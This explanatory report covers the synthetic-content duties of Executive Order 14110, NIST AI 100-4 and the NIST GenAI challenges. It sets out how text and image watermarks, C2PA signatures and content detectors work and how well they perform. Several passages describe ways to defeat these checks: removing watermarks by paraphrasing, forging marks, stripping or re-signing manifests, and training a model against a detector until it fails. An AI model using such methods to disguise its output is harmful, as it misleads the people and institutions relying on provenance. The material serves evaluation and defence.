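# The synthetic content mandate of Executive Order 14110, the report NIST AI 100-4, and the NIST GenAI challenges

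## What the 2023 order asked for, and what came of it

US President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, such as AI-made pictures, cloned voices and machine-written text, and made the Department of Commerce responsible for finding out how people can identify it. Much of the work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST wrote a survey of the available techniques, NIST AI 100-4, and opened NIST GenAI, a series of public challenges that pit AI systems that produce content (generators) against systems that try to detect it (detectors).

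The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined synthetic content as information, "such as images, videos, audio clips, and text", that algorithms, including AI, have significantly modified or generated. Provenance is the origin of content and its history of changes. A watermark is information embedded in the content itself, usually designed to be hard to remove. Detection means judging whether content is synthetic, either by finding a watermark or other provenance record or by looking for traces left by the generating software.

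The order's definition of watermarking covers only AI outputs. The final version of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024) also applies the term to marks on stock photographs and ownership data in television broadcasts. The wider usage matters because people can use the same tools to authenticate genuine photographs as well as to flag artificial ones.

### The duties in Section 4.5

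Biden gave the section two aims: to build up the means of identifying and labelling AI-made content, and to establish the authenticity of digital content that the federal government produces, synthetic or not. The first duty, in Section 4.5(a), was a report. Within 240 days, which means by 26 June 2024, the Secretary of Commerce had to send it to the president's national security adviser and to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and manage. The report had to identify existing standards, tools, methods and practices, and any that science might still develop, for six purposes:

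- authenticating content and tracking its provenance;
- labelling synthetic content, for example with watermarks;
- detecting synthetic content;
- preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material, or intimate imagery of real people without their consent;
- testing the software used for all of these;
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content.

The item on abuse imagery aimed to prevent the material from being made, whereas labels and detectors help people know what they are looking at. NIST therefore gave it a separate chapter in AI 100-4, on measures such as filtering training data, filtering users' requests and blocking outputs.

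Three further duties followed, and two of the deadlines ran from the completion of the step before.

| Duty | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5(a): report on the six subjects | Secretary of Commerce, consulting other agencies | 26 June 2024 |
| 4.5(b): guidance on existing tools and practices for authentication and detection, with periodic updates | Secretary of Commerce, with OMB | 180 days after the report, so about 23 December 2024 |
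| 4.5(c): guidance to federal agencies on labelling and authenticating what they publish | OMB, consulting Commerce, State, Defense, Homeland Security and others | 180 days after the Commerce guidance, so about 21 June 2025 if each step took its full time |
| 4.5(d): consider amending the federal purchasing rules to reflect the guidance | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | None |

The three periods add up to 600 days. Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, about 450 days after he signed the order, so labelling the government's own content would fall to the next administration unless Commerce and OMB finished well ahead of schedule.

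Section 4.5 placed no obligations on private companies. Section 4.2 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests, but it did not require labels or watermarks. The purchasing clause could have affected companies indirectly, because a change to the regulation might have required federal contractors to label or authenticate what they supplied, but the council only had to "consider" a change. AI 100-4 was not binding either. The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that compliance was voluntary, though it expected the report to shape industry practice.

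### From draft to final text

NIST began with a public working group on generative AI and a request for information, which it issued on 21 December 2023. According to its web page for the task, *Synthetic Content* (2023), NIST planned to use the group's work and the responses to write a draft for public comment, and the draft would inform the Secretary's report to the White House.

The Department of Commerce announced the draft on 29 April 2024, alongside three other NIST drafts and the launch of NIST GenAI. It set 2 June as the closing date for comments, 24 days before its own deadline. NIST lists 48 submissions on the draft, more than half of them dated 2 June. Firms with a commercial stake in the techniques were well represented, including Adobe, Truepic, the watermarking companies Digimarc and Verance, and Pindrop, which sells detection of fake voices. C2PA, the industry coalition behind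 an open specification for signed provenance metadata, also commented, as did privacy groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the child-protection organisation Thorn, and a joint group of music-industry associations.

Commerce met its deadline. The White House told Axios in June that the department had submitted a report on authenticating content and on detecting and labelling synthetic content, and that it also covered abuse imagery. AI 100-4 took longer. By the order's 270th day, in July, NIST had finalized three of the April drafts but not AI 100-4. In October the US AI Safety Institute, which is housed within NIST, issued a call for research, *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*, that referred researchers to AI 100-4 as a guide to the open problems. NIST published AI 100-4 on 20 November 2024, the day a new international network of AI safety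 institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco. The network's members committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content.

Between April and November, NIST revised several passages on the purpose of the techniques near the front of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). The April version listed four ways in which transparency about content could reduce risk, including "asserting ownership of content". The November version listed three and left out ownership. It also dropped copyright from the opening list of harms, which now ran from damage to the integrity of information through abuse imagery to fraud. These changes moved the text away from protecting rights holders and towards telling audiences where content came from.

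NIST also became more cautious about how well the techniques work. It added a warning to the summary that the efficacy of many of them is "not fully examined yet" and that most may be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. A table in the draft had matched each approach to its current uses and to the harms it might reduce. In the corresponding chapter of the final version, NIST replaced the table with a diagram of the path from creation through publication to consumption, and remarked that most of the measures discussed apply at creation and consumption. Publication, the stage at which social media platforms spread content, gets less attention.

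NIST kept its view that no single technique is enough, and that high-stakes uses such as election security need several layers of defence.

### Whether the final text was the report or the guidance

The final text looks very much like the report that Section 4.5(a) required. Its summary lists the six subjects in nearly the order's own words, and Covington & Burling's *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2024) states that the text "fulfills § 4.5(a)".

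NIST and Commerce described it differently at every stage. In April 2024 the Department of Commerce called the draft complementary to "a separate report" for the White House. *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), a one-page NIST summary from October, gives the clearest account. NIST explains there that the White House received a memo from the Secretary of Commerce while a "detailed report" was still being finalised. The memo therefore fulfilled the duty in section 4.5(a) five months before AI 100-4 was ready. Covington & Burling's reading is understandable but inconsistent with those dates.

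It is less clear whether AI 100-4 was the guidance due under 4.5(b). The timing fits, since NIST published it about a month before that guidance was due. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its web page on the order as it stood that January, also calls the November text its "first synthetic content guidance report". But the page's list of NIST's tasks under the order includes the White House report and omits the follow-up guidance. The content fits only in part. AI 100-4 covers the subjects the guidance had to include, but NIST presents it as an overview of approaches, with research gaps and issues for consideration, and seldom as a set of steps to take.

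On this evidence, the final text was the long public companion to a short official memo and was not formally either of the documents the order asked for. It would have given Commerce most of the material for the guidance. The word "first" suggests that NIST expected to write more.

### Whether the order is the basis of NIST GenAI

Section 4.5 is a likely policy basis for NIST GenAI. The Department of Commerce announced the programme together with the draft of AI 100-4 and called it "part of NIST's response to the Executive Order". Among other things, the department wanted the programme to make it easier to tell AI output from human work in writing, pictures, video and sound, which is close to the order's item on detecting synthetic content. The item on testing software also supports the connection.

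Section 4.5 required a report and guidance, but no programme of tests. The order called for testing work in Section 4.1(a)(i)(C), which required NIST to start on guidance and benchmarks for testing what AI systems can do, especially where those abilities might cause harm. NIST lists GenAI on its page about the Section 4.1 tasks, beside two other evaluation projects: ARIA, a programme that studies AI in realistic use, and Dioptra, a software tool that measures the effect of attacks on AI systems. The page covers three tasks under one heading and does not match GenAI to any one of them. The benchmarks clause is the closest fit, but a loose one, because the order's examples of harmful capabilities were cybersecurity and biosecurity, while the first GenAI challenge was about telling a machine's summary of news articles from a person's.

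So the written record ties the GenAI challenges more closely to Section 4.1, although their subject is closer to that of Section 4.5. The staff of the challenges and of AI 100-4 also overlapped. Yooyoung Lee and George Awad are among the six people whom NIST credits with AI 100-4 (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), and both were on the team that reported on the first GenAI challenge in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025). *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* thanks three more people whom NIST also acknowledges in AI 100-4, and it takes from AI 100-4 the division of detection into three classes: finding provenance data, automated analysis of the content, and analysis with human help.

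None of this shows that GenAI depended on the order. Iyer and colleagues introduce their programme by citing the spread of deepfakes and the growing difficulty of telling human work from machine work, without mentioning a presidential mandate. That omission is weak evidence that the programme was independent of the order, because they published in June 2025, five months after the order was revoked, when a federal agency had little reason to invoke it.

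The programme's survival is better evidence. NIST scheduled the launch of a new text challenge and an image-watermark challenge for October 2026, 21 months after the revocation, and lists further challenges on images and audio as upcoming. NIST also has older authority for this work. *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* traces the agency's AI work to two statutes as well as to presidential orders. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires it to establish testbeds. The order gave NIST a reason to launch GenAI in April 2024 and a public justification for it, but the programme did not need the order to continue.

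### The revocation, and a bill in Congress

When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, Section 4.5 was about half carried out. Commerce had delivered its report, but its guidance was four weeks overdue, unless AI 100-4 counts as that guidance. OMB's guidance to agencies was not yet due. Even if its deadline ran from the publication of AI 100-4, OMB would have had until May 2025. The purchasing council had no deadline. The revocation left AI 100-4 in place as a survey that nobody was required to follow, but removed the duties that would have changed what the government itself publishes and buys.

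Three days later Trump signed a second order, which directed officials to review actions taken under Biden's order for conflicts with the new policy of American dominance in AI. NIST mentions the review but reports no result for AI 100-4. NIST staff kept citing the report after the review began, as the GenAI pilot report shows, so the agency had evidently not disowned it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still gives NIST a role in combating synthetic media in the legal system and in building up the evaluation of AI, although its recommendations are less binding than a dated instruction to a cabinet secretary.

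A statute would be harder to undo than an executive order. On 9 April 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act, or COPIED Act, with the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), the bill would revive parts of Section 4.5 by requiring the head of NIST to facilitate guidelines for voluntary standards on detection, watermarking and provenance information, including ways to test them. The bill also provides for "grand challenges", which NIST GenAI already resembles.

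The bill would demand much more of companies than the order did. According to the official summary on govinfo (2025), the federal government's publications site, makers of tools for generating or significantly modifying content would have to let users attach provenance information. Large platforms could not remove that information, and developers would need the owner's consent to train AI on copyrighted work that carries it. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the rules, and copyright owners could sue.

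The bill was referred to the Senate's commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and its govinfo record, last updated in February 2026, shows no action since. Bills lapse at the end of the Congress in which they are introduced, which for this bill is in the first days of January 2027.

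## How NIST judged watermarks and C2PA metadata

In AI 100-4, NIST divides the methods of recording provenance into watermarks and metadata. Metadata describes the content and is stored in the same file or in a separate database. NIST drew on experiments from 2024 or earlier, and later work has strengthened some of its doubts about both methods.

### How a covert text watermark works

People can see an overt watermark, such as a logo across a stock photograph, but only software can read a covert one. For text, NIST uses the red/green scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) as an example.

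A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. Before each draw, the watermarking software feeds the previous token into a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses that output to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list for that draw. It then adds a constant to the score of every green token, so that the model picks green tokens more often than chance would predict, without readers noticing.

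The scheme changes the model's word choice most when several words are about equally likely. With a constant of 2, the model picks a green word over a red one that was equally likely beforehand about 88% of the time. But if a red word had a 99% chance to begin with, as "Obama" might after "Barack", the model still writes it about 93% of the time. The scheme therefore does little harm to predictable text, but the watermark is also hard to detect there.

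To check a text, a detector needs the hash function and any secret key, but not the language model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would give:

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, which is also the share of green tokens expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a text with 140 green tokens out of 200 gives z ≈ 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. Short texts are hard to judge because the same share of green tokens gives a lower z. A text with 14 green tokens out of 20 is also 70% green but gives only z ≈ 1.8, and an unmarked text of that length would score at least that high about once in 17 times.

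Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 machine-written passages of 200 tokens each. An average passage contained about 160 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of passages. Most of those it missed were predictable text, typically memorised by the model from a human source. The false positive rate is calculated from the formula, and repetition can make it inaccurate, because if a person keeps using a phrase that happens to be green, the count rises each time. They recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

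### What a watermark has to trade away

NIST describes a watermark as a channel with limited capacity. A designer can use that capacity to carry more information, such as the model's name, or to repeat the same information so that it survives cropping and compression. Changing the content more heavily increases the capacity, but people may notice the distortion. Text has the least capacity because small changes to words are conspicuous and text is easy to edit. Most text watermarks therefore show only that a watermark is present.

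Designers also have to decide who can check for the mark. With a public watermark, anybody can run the detector, and one website can host the detectors of many companies. But a forger can use the same tools to copy the mark or to test whether an altered text evades detection. A private watermark is harder to attack, but every check depends on the company that holds the key, which everybody has to trust, and a reader may have to consult a different service for each AI developer. NIST's research topics included watermarks that anybody can check but that are as secure as private ones.

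Anthropic's text watermark is an example of having to trust the key-holder. Anthropic states that Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, a Google watermark that also uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to steer the choice of each token. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to confirm this from outside the company. A published test detected the watermark on a small local model but found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's word choices that two unmarked Claude models lacked, but the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and did so unevenly across the conditions. An unwatermarked model from another developer also showed a shift of about the same size. When Anthropic later listed the two Claude comparison models as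 marked, one of them began to show a similar shift, which favours the watermark explanation but does not prove it.

### Removal, forgery and open models

Most watermarking schemes that NIST reviewed had proved vulnerable to removal. When researchers used another AI model to paraphrase watermarked texts of about 225 words repeatedly, detection fell to as little as 20%. NIST also cites *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up study of the red/green scheme, which found that paraphrasing reduced detection only slightly in texts longer than about 400 words. These results come from different experiments, so length may not explain the whole gap. An attacker who has learned which words a watermark favours can also remove it from longer texts. Mathematicians have proved that a determined attacker can in principle defeat any text watermark, but their proofs rest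 on assumptions about the attacker's resources that may not hold in practice.

Researchers have proved and confirmed by experiment that attackers can remove any image watermark that stays close to the original pixels. Watermarks built into the whole generation process held up better, though attackers removed some of those too when they had enough marked images or enough access to the detector. NIST found much less research on audio and video watermarking.

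NIST also worried about forgery, which can cause content to be attributed to the wrong model. In one study, detectors accepted forged text as another model's watermarked output 80% of the time. For images, forgery lowered detectors' performance by around 5 to 20%, depending on the watermark. A forged mark on text from a different AI does limited damage if the watermark is only meant to show that some AI wrote the text. Forgery matters much more when the watermark is supposed to identify the model, because a forger could then make abuse imagery appear to come from an innocent developer's model.

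*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, and that a version offered to partners matched or beat published rivals at surviving common changes. This is Google's own evaluation, and common changes are easier to survive than attacks. *MarkNull* (2026) tested the deployed system with 20 images, and the watermark withstood one kind of attack but failed against more advanced ones. The sample is too small to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that the watermark can be removed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a wider survey by Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, also concludes that skilled attackers can still remove the most robust invisible watermarks. It therefore criticises California's AI Transparency Act, which asks for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult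 to remove" as far as that is feasible.

Most watermarking software runs alongside the model, during generation or immediately after it, so a person who downloads an openly released model can switch the watermark off without retraining anything. Developers can train a model to mark its own output, but NIST warned that limited further training might undo this. California's law addresses the problem through distribution. As Young and colleagues describe it, from January 2027 hosting platforms may not knowingly offer generative systems that fail to add durable disclosures.

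### One image through C2PA

Suppose a company's image generator produces a picture of a flooded street, and the company attaches signed metadata under C2PA's specification.

1. The company's software writes a claim about the picture: AI made it, with this tool, on this date. C2PA calls the resulting package a manifest.
2. The software computes a hash of the image data and puts it in the manifest. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.
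3. The company signs the manifest with a private key. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make it.
4. A certificate connects the public key to the company. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, issues it. C2PA (2025) adopted an existing certificate standard, X.509, so that companies could fit the system into what they already run.
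5. A trust list names the issuers that the checking software should accept. People can issue certificates to themselves, and their signatures will be mathematically valid, but their names will not be on the list.
6. When somebody opens the picture, the viewing software checks the signature, looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list, computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

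If every check succeeds, the viewer knows who vouched for the claim and that nobody has changed the protected data since, but not whether the claim is true. NIST compares the signature to the work of a notary, who records that somebody made a statement without confirming it. For instance, a camera may sign a photograph that its own AI has already altered. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds that a legitimate signer can attach a misleading claim, and that an attacker can strip a manifest and sign a new one with different contents. A camera can also sign a photograph of a screen, since it did take the photograph. Sony, which sells C2PA signing for its cameras, offers a three-dimensional check for this in its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, though the service covers only still images.

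### Where the record fails

Metadata is most often lost without any attack. Social media platforms often remove it when a user uploads a file, sometimes to protect the user's privacy. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths still strip C2PA data. A missing manifest is therefore almost no evidence of whether a picture is synthetic.

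Privacy concerns limit how much provenance data platforms should keep. Metadata can reveal where, when and by whom a picture was taken, and NIST warned that such leaks could in extreme cases enable human rights abuses. C2PA recommends that tools record metadata only if the user opts in, but it cannot force careless or malicious toolmakers to comply. A covert watermark that carries personal information is worse in one respect, because it is designed to persist and the user may not know it is there.

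Theft of signing keys undermines the system more directly. A camera that works offline has to store its private key, and a thief who extracts the key can sign a fake as a genuine photograph. NIST noted that experts doubted special security hardware would be enough. Young and colleagues say that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results and that manufacturers need to build protected areas into the hardware.

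NIST also observed that C2PA had been evaluated mainly through its own harms modelling, an exercise to identify who might suffer from misuse of the system. That method cannot show whether the system works. NIST called for outside threat analysis of the system and quantitative tests of its benefits.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues have since published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. It covers versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and concludes that C2PA meets none of its stated security goals. In one case, a photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes checks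 for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

Other failures concerned what the signature covers and how long it lasts. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location recorded in a Google Pixel photograph without the checking tool detecting it, because C2PA lets signers leave parts of a file unprotected. They also replaced timestamps without detection. An image from an Arizona election office's pilot programme passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

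Neal Krawetz, a member of the team, has a stake in the argument because Krawetz's firm, Hacker Factor, publishes SEAL, an alternative signing system that NIST mentions. But the team's examples are concrete, and other people can check the same files. The examples support the recommendation not to rely on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, though C2PA can still be useful when a cooperative company wants to disclose that its software made a picture.

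### C2PA in late 2026

Since NIST's report, C2PA (2026) has extended the specification to live video and plain text documents in version 2.3, dated January 2026. NIST found the default trust list still in progress, but C2PA now has an official list and a conformance programme, launched in 2025, that certifies products. Version 2.3 also lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing device is, and it adopts some suggestions from Golaszewski and colleagues. They report that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns, and that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves.

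International standardisation has been slower. NIST reported in 2024 that C2PA was seeking approval from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's draft standard, *Authenticity of Information* (ISO/DIS 22144), is in the enquiry phase, when national members comment and vote. DIN, the German standards body, lists *Authenticity of information* on its project page under a committee draft number. A committee draft is an earlier stage, so the text may have gone back a step. Golaszewski and colleagues confirmed in April 2026 that C2PA was not an international standard.

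Adoption of C2PA is broad but hard to measure. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that figure doesn't show how many files still have their manifests when people see them. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), a camera mode on Apple's iPhone 18 Pro signs the image data at the sensor and relies on Apple's signature instead of C2PA's system of trust.

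Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 50's duties start to apply, which is also the date of Anthropic's cutoff for watermarked models.

### Why NIST favoured a combination

NIST suggested using signed metadata and robust watermarks together, because metadata carries detailed, attributable information but is easily lost, while a robust watermark carries little information but tends to survive. The watermark can hold an identifier that leads to a copy of the manifest in a database, so a viewer can recover the record after a platform has stripped it. However, most text watermarking schemes don't have enough room for an identifier, and the necessary databases did not exist on a wide scale in 2024.

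Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (hashes that stay similar after small edits). Only 20 gave high confidence. In these, either the attached manifest passed every check, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly. If a platform removes the manifest but leaves the image data alone, the watermark can therefore restore high confidence. If the platform also compresses the image, the hash no longer matches, and the recovered record is only a clue. The analysis assumes that the company created and signed the content in a secure data centre. Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, also has an interest in the result.

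### Labels and public trust

A provenance record helps the public only if people understand the label that displays it. NIST reported a user study in which provenance information lowered trust in manipulated media, as intended. But when the label marked the provenance as incomplete or falsified, participants confused doubts about the record with doubts about the content, and trusted the content less than if they had seen no provenance, even when it was not deceptive. NIST concluded that, if this effect is widespread, showing flawed provenance could be worse than showing none. Expired certificates and checking tools that give conflicting results would produce such labels for pictures that are not deceptive.

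The wording of a label also matters. Readers may take "AI-generated", which describes how content was made, to mean "manipulated", which warns of possible harm. Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by making a trivial AI edit to a real photograph, so that a crude label discredits the whole picture. They recommend showing the public where the edits are and displaying only high-confidence results by default. But people may then come to distrust anything without a verified record, including a bystander's genuine footage of an atrocity.

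## How NIST judged detection, and the tests it called for

A picture without a watermark or manifest can still be synthetic, and then the best evidence may be in the picture itself. An organisation can combine NIST's three kinds of detection by looking for provenance data, running content-based software that searches for traces of generation or editing, and having experts or crowd workers check or supplement the results.

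According to NIST, provenance records may help broad audiences, while other kinds of detection may suit analysts at social media platforms or specialised civil society groups, who decide whether an item is synthetic and what to do about it. NIST doesn't explain this division, but a likely reason is that a detector produces a probability, which may be wrong and which the public may mistake for a fact. The layered approach that NIST wanted for election security would also suit military uses and investigations of abuse imagery.

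The evidence on how well people detect synthetic content was mixed. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users classified 61% to 100% of answers correctly, depending on the subject and language. Another 2023 study found that people did no better than chance on text, and a 2024 study found the same for images, audio and video.

### From features to score to threshold

A content-based detector first turns the content into features, which are properties that software can measure. People could notice some features, such as shadows that don't match the lighting or speech without breathing sounds. Others are imperceptible, such as the noise pattern of a camera sensor or the perplexity of a text, a measure of how improbable its words are, calculated with a language model. Many detectors use a neural network that learns which patterns matter from raw content, instead of relying on hand-picked features.

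An algorithm then combines the features into a score, which users usually read as the probability that the item is synthetic. The algorithm may be a formula written by hand or a model trained on labelled examples. The user sets a threshold and treats every item that scores above it as synthetic. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer authentic items but misses more synthetic ones.

Detectors often do worse on the output of generators they weren't trained on, because they have learned the traces of particular generators. Attackers with access to a language model's weights can also train the model against a detector until the detector performs no better than chance.

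### Why false positives matter so much

The true positive rate is the share of synthetic items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags. Suppose a university receives 10,000 texts, of which AI wrote 500. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 450 AI texts and 950 human ones, so about two thirds of the flagged texts are human. The detector's accuracy, the share of all texts it classifies correctly, is still 90%. A program that labeled every text human would have a higher accuracy, 95%, but detect no AI texts.

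If the university raises the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.01%, the detector will flag about one human text. It will also catch fewer AI texts, but even if it catches only half of them, 250 of its 251 flags will be correct. NIST notes that universities have wrongly accused students of cheating because of detectors, and that some researchers therefore prefer to report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

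The more common measure is AUC, the probability that a random synthetic item scores higher than a random human-made one. AUC covers all thresholds, so two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at strict ones. For example, a detector that scores 5% of human texts above every AI text but ranks everything else perfectly has an AUC of 0.95, yet it catches no AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector that perfectly separates 90% of AI texts from human texts and scores the rest no better than chance also has an AUC of 0.95, but it catches about 90% of AI texts at the same false positive rate.

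### The figures NIST reported in 2024

NIST took its performance figures from studies that used different test data. The wide ranges show that results were unsettled, and they can't be used to rank images, video and audio by detection accuracy. For images from unfamiliar generators, one 2023 study reported accuracy of 61% to 70%, and a 2022 study reported 50% to 62%. A 2023 survey of video detectors reported 62% to 99%. For audio, reported accuracy ranged from 50% to well above 90%, mostly for English speech.

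Text detectors performed little better than chance on short passages. At about 750 words their AUC rose to around 0.9, and the best detectors stayed at about 0.8 or above after paraphrasing. They also classified English text as AI-generated more often when the writer was not a native speaker, which put non-native speakers at greater risk of false accusation.

### Text detectors since then

Commercial text detectors now do much better than those figures suggest. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. Only Pangram kept its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The other two, GPTZero and Originality.ai, stayed at or below 1% on longer texts, as The Decoder reported, but struggled with very short ones. The open-source detector was unusable for accusing people of using AI. It misclassified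 up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on the study.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested detectors on real applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. They counted any flag on essays from the 2020 to 2022 admissions cycles as a false positive, because almost all of those essays predate ChatGPT. The ranges below cover those three years.

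| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one essay wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI written", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI written" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| Pangram: AI only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: AI or mixed | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

How safe the software is therefore depends on how an institution uses it. Pangram's false positive rate rises from at most 0.1% to as much as 11.9% when an institution counts "mixed" verdicts and judges applicants by their worst essay.

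Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English-language test. This is good evidence that current commercial detectors have reduced the bias that NIST described, though applicants to a selective programme probably write better English than many learners do. Five admissions officers judged 100 of the later essays and reached an AUC of 0.70, but GPTZero had supplied the labels, so the figure measures the officers' agreement with GPTZero rather than their accuracy.

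Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 were fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that frontier models wrote from a simple prompt. But when Epoch gave the models five passages by an author and asked them to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, including about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. Epoch did not test paraphrasing tools or human editing.

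### Images, video and audio since then

Results for the other media are much worse. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which tested detectors on deepfakes that circulated in 2024, found that the AUC of open-source detectors was 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 AI-generated or edited images from news, fact-checking sites and social media, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% of the synthetic images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. Some of that advantage may come from knowledge of events. Kimi-K3, for example, rejected a picture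 of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived the fire. Such knowledge would help less with pictures of very recent events. Most detectors also missed small edits to real photographs, even when they correctly accepted the originals.

Ordinary processing makes detectors flag more real photographs as synthetic. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images from 42 generators, altered in 35 ways, including compression and blurring. On the hardest set, the best conventional detector without retraining reached an AUC of only 0.55. Retraining on the paper's data raised the best result to 0.75. Much of the loss from processing came from additional false positives on real images.

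In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had nine video generators continue the first frames of real crisis footage. Seven conventional detectors had scored AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on public test sets, but averaged only 0.44 to 0.57 on the new clips. A group of specially trained AI models caught 46% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after a simulation of sharing on social media. Human reviewers recognised 53% of the clips from closed-source generators as fake.

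Audio researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the false negative rate. (NIST's appendix mistakenly defines it as the point where recall equals the false negative rate, which is 50% for every detector.) In *ML-ITW* (2026), detectors that were nearly perfect on an older benchmark had equal error rates of 40% to 50% on multilingual recordings from social media. *AUDDT* (2025) reports that a detector labeled 82% of real speech fake after speech-enhancement software had cleaned it up.

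By contrast, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's report, states that two of the company's models had a false positive rate of 0.1% and made three errors in 4,524 files on a leaderboard run by another firm, Podonos. Commercial audio detectors may well be far ahead of open-source ones, but a company's account of its own success on one test set is weak evidence of how they would perform on noisy phone calls or unfamiliar languages.

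### A theoretical limit for text, and the reply

Better engineering may not make detection reliable if AI text becomes statistically identical to human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on every possible detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text, which is the largest gap any detector can achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

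It follows that the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. AUC equals the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and averaging the highest values that this rule allows gives the bound:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could catch at most 21% of AI texts.

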